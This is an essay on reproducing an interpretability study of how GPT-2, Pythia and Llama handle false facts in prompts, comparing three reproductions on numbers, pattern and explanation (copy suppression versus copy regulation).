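A rerun can match the original output exactly and still leave the paper's conclusion in doubt. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, observe that papers often leave the meaning of "reproducibility" unclear. For a tracing study, there are three outcomes to check separately:

- **Same numbers.** The original code, prompts and model give the original figures.
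- **Same pattern.** Other prompts or models show an effect in the same direction.
- **Same explanation.** Experiments that could tell rival explanations apart favour the original one.

In 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published three reproductions of one study of how models resolve conflicts between learned facts and false statements in the prompt. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a post about the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, notes that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work.

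### The original study

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model makes an error if it copies "Google" from the false statement instead of ignoring it and answering "Apple". As in Fakepedia, these errors come from the prompt, not from a failure to recall the fact unaided.

The experiments used 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact for GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 attention heads) and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B (32 layers of 32 heads). According to the paper, each model answered all its prompts correctly when they contained no false statement. When a false statement was added, GPT-2 gave the true answer 4% of the time and Pythia 30%.

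To find the components involved, the researchers applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last token and subtracted the true answer's logit from the false answer's. Attention contributed more than the MLPs, mostly in later layers. In GPT-2, two heads supplied about 70% of the support for the true answer: L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), counting from zero. Both attended mainly to the false word and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the true answer's.

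The intervention multiplied a single attention weight in each chosen head:

A_ij ← α · A_ij

Here, i is the last token and j is the false word. Multiplying by α after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the total is no longer 1. With α = 5, a weight of 0.4 becomes 2, which is higher than a softmax can produce. Boosting two heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia this way raised the share of true answers to 50% in both models.

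### The same numbers

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the original code and reran it on the original prompts. For GPT-2, the results were almost identical to the original ones.

| α | True answers, Ortu and colleagues | True answers out of 10,000, Campregher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 4.13% | 412 |
| 5 | 50% | 5,032 |
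| 10 | Not given | 5,274 |

The original figure in the first row comes from an experiment described as removing both heads. The rerun got the same result by setting one attention weight per head to zero, so the original experiment probably did the same. The only mismatch is the best value of α, which was 5 in the original and 10 in the rerun. Campregher and colleagues also boosted random heads in the same layers, and GPT-2 still mostly repeated the false statement, so the effect depends on which heads are boosted.

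Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, had more trouble with the code because the experiments were spread over several branches of the repository and many scripts needed substantial changes before they would run. They fixed coding errors that had caused mismatches and rewrote the plotting scripts in Python.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found that many prompts should have been filtered out of the data. Without the false statement, the true answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of GPT-2's 10,000 prompts and 9,137 of Pythia's. Campregher and colleagues matched the published figures so closely partly because they used the same prompts, including the ones that should have been removed. Dotsinski and colleagues don't identify the cause. It would be useful to check whether the original filter and the later one both added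 a start-of-text token, which can change GPT-2's predictions.

They pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model. On the 6,098 prompts that remained for GPT-2, boosting the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5.0% to 44.6%. The paper reports 46.2% instead of 44.6% because it leaves out answers that were neither the true word nor the false one. It also calls the boost an "ablation", which normally means disabling a component, so a reader working from the text alone could run the opposite experiment.

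*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti et al., 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiments and added a measure based on softmax-normalised logits. Like the original study, it found that the competition takes place mainly in later layers and depends on a few specialised attention heads.

The three studies that agree are independent of the original team, but ML Anthology lists Maria Heuss as an author of all three. They are therefore not independent of one another, which makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

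### The same pattern

Dotsinski and colleagues found the same division between attention and MLPs in Pythia, and the same kind of specialised heads. Neither their Pythia results nor the original results supported the claim that the true answer is most visible at the subject's position in early layers.

The boost's effect had the same direction with new wordings, but its size changed. The table shows the share of all prompts that got true answers, with α = 5. The Llama figures are as reported.

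| Model and prompts | Study | Heads unchanged | Heads boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "Review" in place of "Redefine" | Dotsinski and colleagues | 1.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-2, "Validate" in place of "Redefine" | Dotsinski and colleagues | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-2, both sentences begin "Many people know" | Campregher and colleagues | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-2, only the first sentence begins "Consider" | Campregher and colleagues | 21.9% | 76.5% |
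| GPT-2, second sentence is a question | Dotsinski and colleagues | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original wording | Dotsinski and colleagues | 15% | 22% |

GPT-2 copies most when the second sentence has the same form as the first. Replacing the repeated sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone?" improved accuracy about as much as boosting the heads did in the original experiment. Much of the 96% error rate therefore reflects the repetitive prompt, and tracing these errors largely shows how the model continues a repeated sentence.

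In Llama 3.1 8B, support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling the head that most favoured the false answer helped only slightly, as did boosting the two that most favoured the true one. Either Llama has no such specialised heads or the logit lens failed to find them. Testing the method on a known mechanism would help to show which is true. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, for example, applied a different tracing method to GPT-2 small on a task that others had already explained. A search that finds known heads in Llama but no specialised heads for this task would be much better evidence that there are none.

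The topics of the prompts most affect how the original result should be interpreted. Over half of GPT-2's prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and nearly all of these are about which company makes a product. As in ParaRel, the subject often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". After the boost, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in "Internet and Telecom".

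Campregher and colleagues measured how often the subject of a prompt contained the true answer. It did in 62% of GPT-2's prompts, and with α = 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of those correctly but only 23% of the rest. For Pythia, the subject contained the answer in 29% of prompts, and the difference in accuracy was smaller. Where the subject did not contain the answer, the boost raised Pythia's share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

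They also found that a head's role can depend on the type of answer. Pythia's head L24H5 favoured the false statement when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the dataset was only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have discarded it. Such reversals were more common in Pythia than in GPT-2. This might be due to Pythia's size, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

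### The same explanation

In all the studies, boosting the attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 made GPT-2 repeat the false statement less often, but the explanations differ. The heads might detect false answers, or they might suppress copying regardless of whether the statement is true. Testing a prompt that states the truth, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple", can distinguish between these explanations.

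| Explanation | What the heads do | Expected effect of boosting them when the prompt states the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of falsehoods | Lower answers that conflict with what the model has learned | Little change |
| General copy suppression | Lower any word that the model is about to repeat from the prompt | Fewer true answers |
| Copy regulation | Discourage false copies and encourage true ones | As many true answers or more |

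Campregher and colleagues ran this test and found fewer true answers. In GPT-2, the share of true answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia, it also fell below 70% at α = 10, and the model often output "the" or "also" instead. They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

Earlier work on L10H7 supports these findings. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a head that lowers a word's score when earlier layers already predict the word and it has appeared in the text. This process does not depend on whether the word is true. *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing) reports that L10H7 and, to a lesser extent, L11H10 do this on text in general, and that the process explains 76.9% of their behaviour.

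Wiegman and colleagues disagree, describing the heads as copy regulators that penalise copying a false statement and reward copying a true one. They also found that boosting several of the heads together can improve accuracy by more than their separate effects combined, and that suppressing heads that copy improves it further. That result fits either explanation, since both predict fewer false copies.

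The test with true statements favours general copy suppression but is inconclusive. Boosted attention weights lie outside the model's normal range, so disruption may explain some of the lost answers. The random-head control does not rule this out, because it used prompts with false statements. GPT-2 also repeats nearly all the true statements before any boosting, which leaves little room for improvement. A better test would weaken the heads instead, by setting α between 0 and 1, and measure the logit of the true answer. This logit should rise under general copy suppression and fall under copy regulation.

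Whichever explanation is right, the boost does not seem to improve recall much. In the question format, it reduced false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 prompts now received neither answer, and the paper's figure of 94% true answers excludes them. Stopping the model from copying the false answer often doesn't lead it to the true one. The H-Neurons replication showed a similar gap between predicting errors and preventing them.

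### Why a claim can fail after a successful rerun

The overlap between subjects and answers shows how an exact rerun can hide a limitation. The overall share of true answers is an average over two groups of prompts, weighted by their size. For GPT-2 with α = 10, it is

0.62 × 71% + 0.38 × 23% ≈ 53%

The same calculation would give 37% if only 29% of the prompts contained the answer, as in Pythia's set, and 23% if none did. A rerun on the original prompts keeps the weights fixed and gives 53% every time.

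In causal inference, the theory of transportability describes when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability research needs this theory. Its simplest method is to reweight the groups, which works only if the effect within each group stays the same. The differences between domains and wordings make that doubtful here.

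Joshi and colleagues also warn that researchers often call a component "the mechanism" when patching has not shown it to be either necessary or unique. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The reviewers judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects the papers' wording more than what the researchers believed.

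Moving a claim to another model raises a further question, which is what would count as finding the same mechanism there. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible kinds of match:

- what the component does
- where it is in the model
- when it develops in training
- how it interacts with other components
- what region of the model's weights it occupies

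A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 7 need not do the same job in two models. Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained from nine random seeds. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case, but their positions varied much more than their timing, even between seeds of the same size. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not their effect on the output. Still, the result suggests that a replication in a new model should search again for heads with the same function rather than reuse the original layer and head numbers.

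Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal claim. They list three for activation patching, all useful for judging the attention experiment.

| Assumption | What it would mean here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen components cover every causal pathway | Only L10H7 and L11H10 support the true answer in GPT-2 | They supply about 70% of the support, so other heads contribute |
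| The intervention doesn't activate other pathways | Boosting the heads changes only the competition between the two answers | Many prompts receive a third answer, so this is doubtful |
| The measure reflects the property of interest | A true answer shows that the model recalled the fact | The answer is often in the subject's name |

The first assumption matters mainly to readers who draw broader conclusions from the result, because Ortu and colleagues did not claim that the two heads were the only route. The third assumption is the biggest problem for the idea that the boost strengthens factual recall.

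Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the result does not estimate how common such sections are in the field. In a second check, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. They also found no such sections, but this material was unlikely to reveal one.

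They ask authors to test at least one assumption and to say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For the GPT-2 experiment, that could mean reporting results separately for prompts where the subject contains the answer and prompts where it doesn't, and limiting the claim about recall to the second group.
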